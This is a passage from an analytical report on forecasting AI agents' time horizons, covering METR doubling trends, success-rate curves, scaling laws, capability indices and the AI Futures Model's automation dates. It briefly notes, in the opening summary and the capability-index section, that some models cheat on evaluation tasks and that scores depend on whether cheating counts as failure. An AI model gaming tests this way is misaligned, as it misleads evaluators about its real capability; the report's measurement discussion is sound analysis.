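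- Small differences between two leading models don't survive the shortage of long tasks, and a horizon for a model that cheats often means little without the rule for scoring those runs.
- The 80% horizon is too sensitive to the choice of curve to support a precise date for the strict question.
- Forecasts for judgment-heavy work don't survive the choice of tasks. Better timing or more software tasks wouldn't fix this, because the missing evidence is about a different kind of work.

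## From a fitted trend to a date

If the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, one formula converts the trend into a waiting time:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. Going from a 40-hour horizon to 80 hours takes one doubling, or 3.6 months at the pace Faisal reports. Reaching 167 hours, one working month, takes 2.06 doublings, or 7.4 months.

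Each cell of the table gives the months until the horizon reaches 80 hours and, after the slash, 167 hours. Of the doubling times, 2.9 months is METR's January estimate for growth since 2024, 4.3 months is its January estimate for growth since 2023, and seven months is the long-run figure.

| Present horizon | Doubling in 2.9 months | 3.6 months | 4.3 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 8.7 / 11.8 | 10.8 / 14.6 | 12.9 / 17.5 | 21.0 / 28.4 |
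| 20 hours | 5.8 / 8.9 | 7.2 / 11.0 | 8.6 / 13.2 | 14.0 / 21.4 |
| 40 hours | 2.9 / 6.0 | 3.6 / 7.4 | 4.3 / 8.9 | 7.0 / 14.4 |
| 60 hours | 1.2 / 4.3 | 1.5 / 5.3 | 1.8 / 6.4 | 2.9 / 10.3 |

To get a calendar date, a forecaster must also choose a start date. METR plots each horizon against the model's release date. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and that METR's update followed in November. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from mid-September, a model with an 80-hour horizon would come out in early January 2027, and one with a 167-hour horizon in late April. If measurement again takes about two months, the results would appear in March and late June. The easy question is about published results, so March is the more relevant date, assuming someone has 20 suitable tasks ready by then.

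### Which measurements to fit

The doubling time in the formula comes from a line fitted to past models, and the forecaster has to choose which models to include. METR uses only leading models, which makes sense for predicting when the first agent will reach a target. But this leaves few data points. In January 2026, METR counted only 11 leading models among the 14 it had retested.

With so few points, one model can change the estimated doubling time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes in METR's January figures. OpenAI's o3 came out less than two months later with 121 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes that November. A line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, while starting the line at o3 gives 5.2 months. From a 40-hour horizon, the slower trend reaches 167 hours three months later than the faster one.

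Measurement error also changes the estimated doubling time more when the trend covers a short period. According to METR, the error bars on a single horizon have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. If horizons really double every four months, they double three times in a year. If the last model's measured horizon is half its true value, a forecaster using that year's data sees two doublings and calculates a doubling time of six months. If it is twice the true value, the forecaster sees four doublings and calculates three months. Horizons doubled nearly twelve times between GPT-2 and o3, so over that period the same error changes the estimated doubling time by less than a tenth.

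A fit over a longer period is more precise, but it may describe a pace that no longer applies. At the doubling times METR found since 2019, 2023 and 2024, the horizon would grow from 40 to 167 hours in 13.3, 8.9 and 6.0 months, respectively. Choosing between these doubling times means judging which past period the coming months will resemble. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* used a pace since 2024 of about four months per doubling and projected a horizon of one working month by the end of 2027.

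A good reason to give the early years less weight is that horizons began to grow faster around September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Moss thinks a line with a bend at that point looks better on METR's original chart than a straight one, and doubts that the oldest models help with forecasting at all. The argument against starting the fit late is that there have been few independent advances since 2024. If one training method produced most of the recent growth, the recent slope mostly measures how quickly developers adopted that method.

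The last choice is whether to include models that are too good for the test. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its January tasks and leaves those models out of the fit. This prevents very uncertain measurements from influencing the trend as much as good ones, but it also makes growth look slower than it was. A model with a true horizon of 15 hours stays in the fit if it is measured at 12 hours but drops out if it is measured at 18, so the fit includes the low errors without the high ones that would balance them.

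It would be better to record such a model's value as "more than 16 hours". Medical researchers record survival times this way for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, because they know only the minimum. The model would still count as evidence of growth, but its exact value would not affect the fitted trend.

### The October 2026 projection

Malo and colleagues ask whether companies will start building the software they now buy. They estimate how fast agents are improving by fitting one line to the leading models in METR's data since 2023 and another to those since 2019, leaving out any model with a time horizon above 16 hours. They bootstrap over the models to get a range of dates.

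The line since 2023 has a doubling time of 129 days (interval 102 to 154), or about a sevenfold increase per year. The table shows when each line reaches a working week and a working month.

| Target | Line since 2023 | Line since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, 50% success | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| 167 hours, 50% success | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| 167 hours, 80% success | September 2028 | August 2030 |

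The faster line puts 167-hour tasks at 50% success between April 2027 and February 2028. Malo and colleagues don't give a date for 80 hours, but one more doubling after December 2026 would reach it in April 2027.

The two lines differ by 14 months at 167 hours. They already differ by 11 months at 40 hours, so most of the disagreement is about how capable agents are now. METR's November update put the best models at about 40 hours a year before the slower line reaches that level. A forecaster who accepts that measurement can still believe in slower growth, but should start the slower line at 40 hours in September 2026. At seven months per doubling, it then reaches 167 hours in about November 2027, a year earlier than in the table. The update isn't a clean test of the slower line, because it used new tasks that may be easier or harder than earlier tasks of the same length.

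The range of dates is also too narrow because it reflects only which models happened to be in the fit, not uncertainty about METR's tasks or how long they take humans. It also assumes the fitted line stays straight. Malo and colleagues call the result an extrapolation rather than a forecast. The METR series in their data ends with models released in April 2026.

As a check, they fitted a line to leading models from 2023 and 2024 only, then compared it with the eight that came later. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. A factor of 3.6 in task length is 1.85 doublings, so if the earlier line doubled every seven months, agents were about 13 months ahead of it.

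All eight models landed above the line, but this is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be. If each model independently had an even chance of landing on either side, the probability of all eight landing above would be 1 in 256. But the models share training methods, and each developer builds on its own previous model, so one lasting improvement could lift them all. The check still shows that an error in the slope can last for more than a year and affect every new model, which a range based on scatter around the line doesn't allow for.

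### Requiring a higher success rate

All of these dates except the one in the last row of the table are for 50% success. To convert them to other success rates, a forecaster needs to know how quickly an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, measured in human working time, and one failure ruins the whole task.

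Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the 50% horizon h works like a half-life. The probability of success on a task of length t is

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 40-hour horizon succeeds on 25% of 80-hour tasks and about 6% of 167-hour tasks. Solving the formula for the task length at which the success rate is s gives

horizon at success rate s = h × ln(s) ÷ ln(0.5)

For 80% success the factor is 0.32, and for 99% it is 0.0145. An agent that completes 40-hour tasks half the time would complete 13-hour tasks 80% of the time and 35-minute tasks 99% of the time. The wait for higher reliability is the number of doublings needed to make up the difference, multiplied by the doubling time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, 80% success on tasks of a given length comes about 6 months after 50% success, and 99% success comes about 22 months after.

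METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than this model predicts. In the original paper, they are a quarter to a sixth as long as the 50% horizons. The longest horizon in Malo and colleagues' data, for an AI model released in April 2026, is 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%, a 5.6-fold difference. That ratio is rough because 17.4 hours is beyond the range METR can measure reliably.

Gus Hamilton later found a likely reason, and Ord accepted it. In Hamilton's analysis, an agent's chance of failing in each minute goes down as the task goes on, perhaps because an agent that has survived the first hours has probably understood the job. Hamilton used the next simplest model, the Weibull distribution, in which

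success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^K)

This is Ord's model if K is 1, and the failure rate falls over time if K is below 1. K was below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6, and was about 0.4 for people. With K at 0.6, the 80% horizon is between a sixth and a seventh of the 50% horizon, which is closer to what METR measures than the ratio from Ord's model.

The table shows how many months each curve adds to a 50% date, given a doubling time of 3.6 months. The last column uses METR's logistic curve with the measured ratio of 1 to 5.6.

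| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (K = 0.6) | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.9 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| 90% | 9.8 | 16.3 | 14.2 |
| 99% | 22.0 | 36.6 | 29.7 |

The two curves that fit better agree to within a month at 80% reliability. At 99% they differ by seven months, and nobody has the data to choose between them. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because broken tasks and small choices of method would affect them too much. It expects them to grow at a rate similar to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates to each other. If horizons at higher reliability instead grow more slowly than the 50% horizon, the extra wait for higher reliability will get longer over time.

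For the strict question, METR's curve implies that agents will reach 80% success on 80-hour tasks 12.6 months after they reach 50% success on 40-hour tasks. Counting from September 2026, that gives autumn 2027, or autumn 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months. Both dates are lower bounds, because the strict question covers harder work than METR's tasks.

Moss's much lower estimate of the 80% horizon would add more time. In Moss's version with exponential growth, requiring 80% success delays a one-month horizon by 5 months for a task of typical difficulty for its length, and by 25 months for a randomly chosen task. The delay for random tasks matters for delegating work. But METR staff replied that their curve already includes every run on tasks of a given length, so it should be close to the figure for random tasks. One of them suggested that Moss's figure is so low because the model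 treats errors in METR's estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. If so, the extra delay is largely due to those errors.

### Why small gains in accuracy matter

Counting steps instead of minutes gives another version of Ord's model. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and every step must be right, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

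steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, and at 99.9%, 693. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps, so shrinking gains in single-step accuracy can produce exponential growth in the length of task a model can complete. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) credits this point to a 2025 paper by Sinha and colleagues, which distinguishes planning a task from carrying out a plan already made.

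This matters for forecasting because short tests can make progress look finished. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% on single steps looks small, and a test of single steps may not detect it. On a long job it has the same effect as an improvement from 90% to 95%.

The formula fails if agents can correct their mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage. The agent can then complete 693 steps instead of 69 without making fewer errors per step. This fits Greenblatt's view of why agents can do much longer tasks when the results are easy to check. A forecaster therefore can't estimate the horizon on long tasks from single-step accuracy alone.

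It also fails if errors come in clusters. An agent that gets 99% of steps right on average completes a 200-step task 13% of the time if its errors are independent. If it instead gets 99.9% of steps right on half of the tasks and 98.1% on the other half, its average is still 99%, but it completes 82% of the first half and 2% of the second, or 42% overall. A long task in a familiar area may therefore be easier than a short one in an unfamiliar area.

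Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs on a task usually all succeed or all fail. That fits this picture, although the finding concerns separate attempts and not the steps within one. If agents fail mostly on particular kinds of task, raising their success rate from 50% to 80% requires new skills, not just more care on each step.

### Whether the line stays straight

The projection formula assumes exponential growth, and the case for that is mostly empirical. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so its method doesn't force them onto an exponential curve. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves for models from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. But several other curves also fit the newer data.

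Moss fitted four types of trend to the January version of METR's data. In one, ability grows linearly over time, so the horizon grows exponentially. Two others, a quadratic and a power law, allow growth to speed up, and the fourth levels off. All four fit about equally well, but they give different dates. The ranges in the table are 95% credible intervals.

| Shape | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
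|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Leveling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss's exponential curve predicts one-month tasks a year later than Malo and colleagues' trend line since 2023, although both double about every 4.3 months. A likely explanation is that Moss's month has about 730 hours, counting nights and weekends, while theirs has 167 working hours. Those lengths are 2.1 doublings apart, or nine months at that pace. The dates in Moss's table are therefore better for comparing the shapes of the curves than for predicting when AI agents will handle tasks that take a working month.

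METR staff objected that the other shapes would fit poorly if Moss included models back to 2019, and guessed that an exponential and a slightly faster power law would fit best. Moss added the older models and still found little difference in fit, but a single smooth curve did not capture the visible change of pace well.

#### Faster than exponential

To put superexponential growth into a formula, suppose the next doubling takes D months and every later one is shorter by a fixed fraction r. The time for n doublings is then

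D + D(1 − r) + D(1 − r)² + … = D × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) ÷ r

As the number of doublings n grows, (1 − r)ⁿ shrinks toward zero and the total time they take approaches D ÷ r. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite three years from the start.

The table gives the months to several targets from 40 hours, when the next doubling takes 3.6 months. A working year is 2,000 hours.

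| Each doubling, compared with the one before | 167 hours | One working year | 125 working years | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 7.8 | 25.7 | 84 | Never |
| Same length | 7.4 | 20.3 | 45 | Never |
| 5% shorter | 7.2 | 18.1 | 34 | 72 |
| 10% shorter | 7.0 | 16.1 | 26 | 36 |
| 20% shorter | 6.6 | 12.9 | 17 | 18 |

The whole range of shapes moves the date by about five weeks for a working month and by five and a half years for 125 working years. A forecast of multi-week tasks depends very little on this kind of gradual bending because only one or two doublings remain. The bending would have mattered much more in 2023, when horizons were a few minutes.

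Forecasts of full automation extend the trend through many more doublings. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses METR's trend in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) to predict when AI could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI developer. One parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. METR's Thomas Kwa pointed out that changing this parameter alone can move the predicted date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. One of the model's developers replied that ordinary exponential growth gives 2035 with their own settings, and that settings with slowing growth allow arbitrarily late dates.

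The project's main argument for a superexponential curve is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. If the horizon is the length up to which AI keeps up with people, it would then be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. One objection is that even an extremely capable AI is a finite system, so its horizon could pass 10, 100 and then 1,000 years and still be finite. The objection is right under METR's definition, which uses a fixed success rate rather than a comparison with people. But growth could still speed up for a long time before it levels off.

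AI may also speed up AI research, which would shorten the time each doubling takes even if every doubling remained equally hard. Many researchers say this is already happening, although the project considers the size of the effect unclear.

The data so far provide little evidence about either idea. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, and the data barely changed the prior estimate of that date. On a chart that begins in 2019, the faster growth since 2024 looks superexponential, but a single speed-up would look much the same. The two explanations imply different futures, because superexponential growth requires doubling times to keep getting shorter.

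The horizon of the best models doubled about three times between late 2025 and METR's November update. If each doubling had been 10% shorter than the last, the 89-day doubling time that METR estimated in January would have fallen to about 65 days. Faisal instead reports a doubling time of about 110 days. Because the 89-day and 110-day figures come from different tasks and perhaps different periods, they are only weak evidence for a single change of pace over doublings that keep getting shorter.

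Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the shape parameter well, and built a simpler model without it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes this model, which has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Kwa's model starts from how fast AI software becomes more efficient and assumes no superexponential growth, but its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is still 2032. Kwa built the model and wrote it up in about 15 hours, and most of its inputs are educated guesses.

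#### Slower than exponential

Growth that levels off follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first. METR did not fit one because it had seen no slowdown, and because small changes in the data greatly change the predicted ceiling when only the early part of the curve is available.

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve using leading models up to November 2025. The curve was steepest in June 2025, which would mean growth had already started to slow. Its average squared error was about a twelfth that of METR's exponential curve, but they acknowledge that this isn't a fair comparison. They chose their curve to minimize errors in the time horizons themselves, where the few longest ones dominate, while METR minimizes errors in the logarithms of the horizons.

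Newer models have exceeded the ceiling of this S-curve. A curve of this type is steepest at half its ceiling. METR's figures around that point were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the ceiling would be between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 passed that in November 2025, and the best models are now at about 40 hours.

The reasoning behind Ge and colleagues' curve holds up better than the curve itself. They suggest that capability is the product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve. Larger models and more data drove the early growth, and as those gains faded, training models to reason drove further growth. The product can look roughly exponential while new technologies keep arriving, but it levels off after the last one. They estimate that gains from reasoning would begin to slow in June 2026 and that progress would level off soon afterwards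 without another breakthrough. A horizon of 40 hours in November doesn't fit that timing, but they are right that past growth can't show whether the next breakthrough will come.

A more specific version of this argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. When developers began to scale this up for reasoning models, it used only a small share of their computing power, so they could multiply it many times without using much more in total. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total does, so the extra growth should end. More broadly, the AI Futures Project argues that limits on chips, investment, energy or skilled staff could slow the growth of computing power itself.

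If the gains from reinforcement learning run out, horizons might go back to doubling every seven months. A slowdown that began at 40 hours would put a 167-hour horizon 14.4 months away, or 11 months away if it began after one more doubling at the current pace. Some forecasters expected the slowdown in 2026 or 2027, and METR's November figures don't show it yet. A forecaster who gives it a substantial probability should work out separate dates for the fast and slow cases, because a sudden change in doubling time from 3.6 to 7 months moves the date for multi-week tasks far more than any of the gradual changes in the table.

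## Forecasting from compute and scaling laws

Models improve because developers use more computing power, gather better data and find better methods. A line fitted to release dates leaves out these inputs and treats time as the cause of progress. If these inputs drive the time horizon, a forecaster who knows how they will grow could predict a slowdown or a speed-up before it appears on METR's chart.

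The forecast then depends on three relationships, and the evidence for them gets weaker from the first to the last. Compute and data determine how well a model predicts text, prediction error has some relation to benchmark scores, and those scores have some relation to the length of task an agent can finish.

### From compute to prediction error

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Developers score it by looking up the probability it gave to each actual next token in a test text, for example "chocolate" after "I really like" (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). They then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results to get the model's loss, also called log-perplexity. A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−0.91), or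 about 40%.

The podcast CoRecursive explains the success of ever larger training runs with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. They found that loss falls as a power law in compute, data and model size. The version most researchers now use comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

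L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The other constants come from fitting the curve to many small training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues got E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

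For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Ten times the compute, divided evenly between a larger model and more data, lowers the loss to 1.86. Another tenfold increase lowers it to 1.81, and each further one reduces it by less than the one before.

This link is well supported as long as the developer keeps the same training recipe. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes predicting that model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A change in recipe changes the constants in the scaling law, so forecasters use effective compute, which multiplies the amount of compute by the recipe's relative efficiency. For example, a developer who uses four times the compute with a recipe three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute.

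Efficiency gains are hard to estimate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public methods and each year's public data, from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient, nearly doubling every year. But their runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, while leading models passed 10²⁴ around 2023. They also had to compare models by benchmark scores, because loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different data.

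The formula has no term for tasks, so a forecaster can know a 2028 model's loss to two decimal places without knowing whether the model will finish a three-week project.

### From prediction error to capability

Pretraining is only part of how developers make an agent. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan is one of the people who discovered scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

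OpenAI's models show how much the second stage can matter. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from later training. A forecaster who tracked only loss would have seen almost no progress in the period when horizons began to grow faster.

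The best measurement of this link comes from open models, whose loss anyone can calculate. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov fitted a formula to 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from its base model's loss and its release date, which together explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open models improved (interval 35% to 75%). Roughly half of recent progress would therefore not show up in the loss. Ivanov isn't sure that the figure applies to the leading closed models, whose developers may devote a different share of their effort to reinforcement learning.

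### Observational scaling laws

One way around the problem is to start from benchmark scores rather than the loss. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used about 100 existing models instead of training their own. They found that a model that does well on one standard test tends to do well on the others. Using principal component analysis, they reduced the scores to a few underlying abilities, the first of which explained most of the differences between models.

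Their forecast then has two steps. Within a family of models that share a recipe, ability S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

S = θ·log(C) + ν

Each family has its own θ and ν, because some developers get more ability from the same compute. The second step is common to all families and turns ability into a success rate p on a harder test:

log(p/(1−p)) = a + b·S

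This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, with ability in place of task length. When fitted to weaker models, it predicted GPT-4's scores on agent tests well. The method takes little compute and works across developers, but its second step can't be fitted unless some models already succeed at the harder test some of the time.

Pimpale, Højmark, Scheurer and Hobbhahn applied the idea to leading agents in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). They compared six methods, two of which predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. The other four first predicted an intermediate score, either the main component of benchmark performance or an Elo rating, which comes from people choosing the better of two chatbots' answers. The researchers back-tested the methods on 38 models by fitting each method to earlier models and predicting the scores of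 later ones. For their actual forecasts, they used release date to predict Elo rating, then Elo rating to predict agent benchmark scores.

"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that by the start of 2026, agents in a simple harness would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to open-source programs, and that the best agents would solve 87%. Around that date, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 74% in a simple harness and about 81% in Anthropic's own tests, so the first forecast was about 20 points too low and the second about 6 points too high. The models improved roughly as much as expected, but elaborate harnesses added about 7 points rather than the 33 implied by the forecast. As the paper noted, its forecast left out recent gains from letting models reason for longer, which probably explains part of the low estimate.

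That is a respectable result for a forecast one year ahead. But most SWE-bench repairs take a programmer less than an hour, and forecasters can't use the same curve to predict when agents will complete 80-hour projects until someone has a set of such projects on which agents score above zero.

### From a capability index to a time horizon

The ECI can serve as S for long tasks. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A forecaster can convert points into hours by matching models' ECI scores with their METR time horizons.

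| Model | ECI | METR's 50% horizon | Horizon on a line from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 60 minutes | 67 minutes |
| o3 | 147.1 | 2.0 hours | 2.9 hours |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 3.6 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 5.3 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 12 hours | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the ECI rose by 28.8 points while the horizon doubled 7.5 times, so one doubling corresponds to about 3.8 points. The horizons of the models in between are within a factor of 1.5 of the line this implies. At 14 ECI points a year, horizons would double every 3.3 months, close to the 3.6 months in METR's November update.

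The line puts an 80-hour horizon at about 165.5 points. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, so at 14 points a year, some model should have reached 165.5 in late August. In November, METR put the horizon of the best models, including one that OpenAI released in September, at about 40 hours. The line therefore overestimated the horizon by at least a factor of two, unless METR's new tasks are harder than old ones of the same length. The error was larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose 161 points correspond to 36 hours, while METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, gave it 11.3 hours.

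The mapping is unreliable partly because the top of the line depends on a single imprecise horizon. If Opus 4.6's true horizon is at the bottom of METR's interval, each doubling of the horizon takes 4.6 points, and if it is at the top, each takes 2.9. The mapping can help check a date from METR's trend, but it deserves little weight of its own.

The two measures also agree partly because the same training improves both. Epoch AI tested whether four measures of progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. The ECI and the time horizon did, but an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, did not. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed reinforcement learning at that unusual setup. The same could be true of much multi-week work, in which case the ECI would keep rising while agents' results on that work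 lagged.

Even the slope of 14 points a year may depend on which company is in the lead. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 for OpenAI's models, but only in late 2025 for Anthropic's. The industry's trend looked steady because one company took the lead from the other.

### Tests of precursor skills

Another approach is to directly measure simple skills that long projects require. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues chose persistence, dexterity and adaptability. They wrote programs that generate small test tasks for each skill, so nobody has to build every task by hand. Scores on one adaptability test, borrowed from developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, and three others had correlations above 0.8. Scores on a test that takes only about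 ten steps also correlated with scores on several evaluations that take hundreds.

Such tests cost almost nothing compared with timing a person on an 80-hour task. The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because newer models are better at nearly everything, and any two tests whose scores improve with release date will correlate. Brown and colleagues correctly predicted SWE-bench scores, but with wide error bars. A precursor test would be more convincing if it predicted which of two equally recent models does better on long tasks.

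### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model is the most detailed attempt to connect compute to working agents. It predicts when the Automated Coder will arrive, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. That is a higher bar than finishing some 80-hour tasks, but agents would have to handle long projects to meet it.

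The model simulates how effective compute grows as developers buy more hardware and find better algorithms. As AI improves, it speeds up the search for algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster. In the model, the Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches a level set by the forecaster, and the whole forecast depends on that choice.

The model originally used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. It assumed a relation between effective compute and horizon, picked the horizon an Automated Coder would have, and read off the corresponding compute. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this anchor has huge weaknesses. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The forecast date also depends heavily on the disputed superexponential curve.

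In August they added two more anchors. One uses revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes the software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. In its simplest form this anchor needs only three numbers:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

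Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. On these estimates, reaching the required uplift takes log₂(19), or 4.2, doublings, which take 21 months and end in May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Estimate changed | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
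| Present uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

All five dates fall within 20 months of each other, a far narrower range than the horizon anchor gives when its growth curve changes. The range of present uplifts is realistic. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April, gave an average of 4, up from 1.25 seven months earlier, so the excess over 1 had grown twelvefold. Lifland and colleagues suspect that employees overestimate the effect, but a constant exaggeration would leave the growth rate roughly unchanged.

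Lifland and colleagues found that the three anchors give similar dates, which they take as mildly encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts, because all three anchors use the same simulation of compute and algorithms. Uplift also doesn't measure whether agents can handle multi-week tasks. Engineers could become several times faster using agents that can only finish half-day jobs, as long as there are many such jobs and someone competent assigns them.

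### Tasks that models cannot yet do

All these methods need some current performance to extrapolate from. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, a 2025 Epoch AI newsletter, Erdil argues that this makes them unreliable for the most important cases. Extrapolation works for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, but it badly underestimates progress on tasks that AI can't do at all. Erdil's best example is a 2016 table of what AI could do, by the computer scientist Andrew Ng. It had no entry for answering questions, programming or mathematics, the abilities that people cared about most in 2025.

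Erdil proposes reasoning from the human brain instead. The brain performs around 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a person lives about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30, so 10²⁴ operations of training should be enough for human-level skill, given the right algorithm. Developers have had that much compute since about 2023, but they lack the algorithm. Evolution found one with at most 10⁴⁵ operations of search. Erdil guesses that AI developers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ so far and will use a thousand times as much by 2030. If the required amount is equally likely to be at any remaining power of ten up to 10⁴⁵, the chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 is roughly 3 in 15, or 20%. Erdil halves this because the model may be wrong, then says the true figure should be significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

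The objection is that no measurement connects any of these quantities to a task. The 20% comes almost entirely from choosing 10⁴⁵ as the upper limit; with a limit of 10³⁶, the same method gives 50%. The method also gives a single probability for human-level AI, so it can't distinguish a three-week software project from a three-week research project. Extrapolators have missed new abilities in the past, but that doesn't show that reasoning from compute would have predicted them.

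The right method depends on the question. Agents already finish some multi-week software projects with clear tests, so we can extrapolate from their success rate, and by Erdil's rule that is the better method. The strict question also includes judgment-heavy work, where agents' success rate may still be close to zero. The lack of a trend there is weak evidence that success is far away, and Erdil's argument is a good reason to keep the range of dates wide on the early side as well as the late side.

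### When the loss began to fall faster

Outsiders had little recent data on pretraining at the leading companies until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of its base models on a fixed set of the company's own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict, so loss is the measure to track. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability given to the right token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

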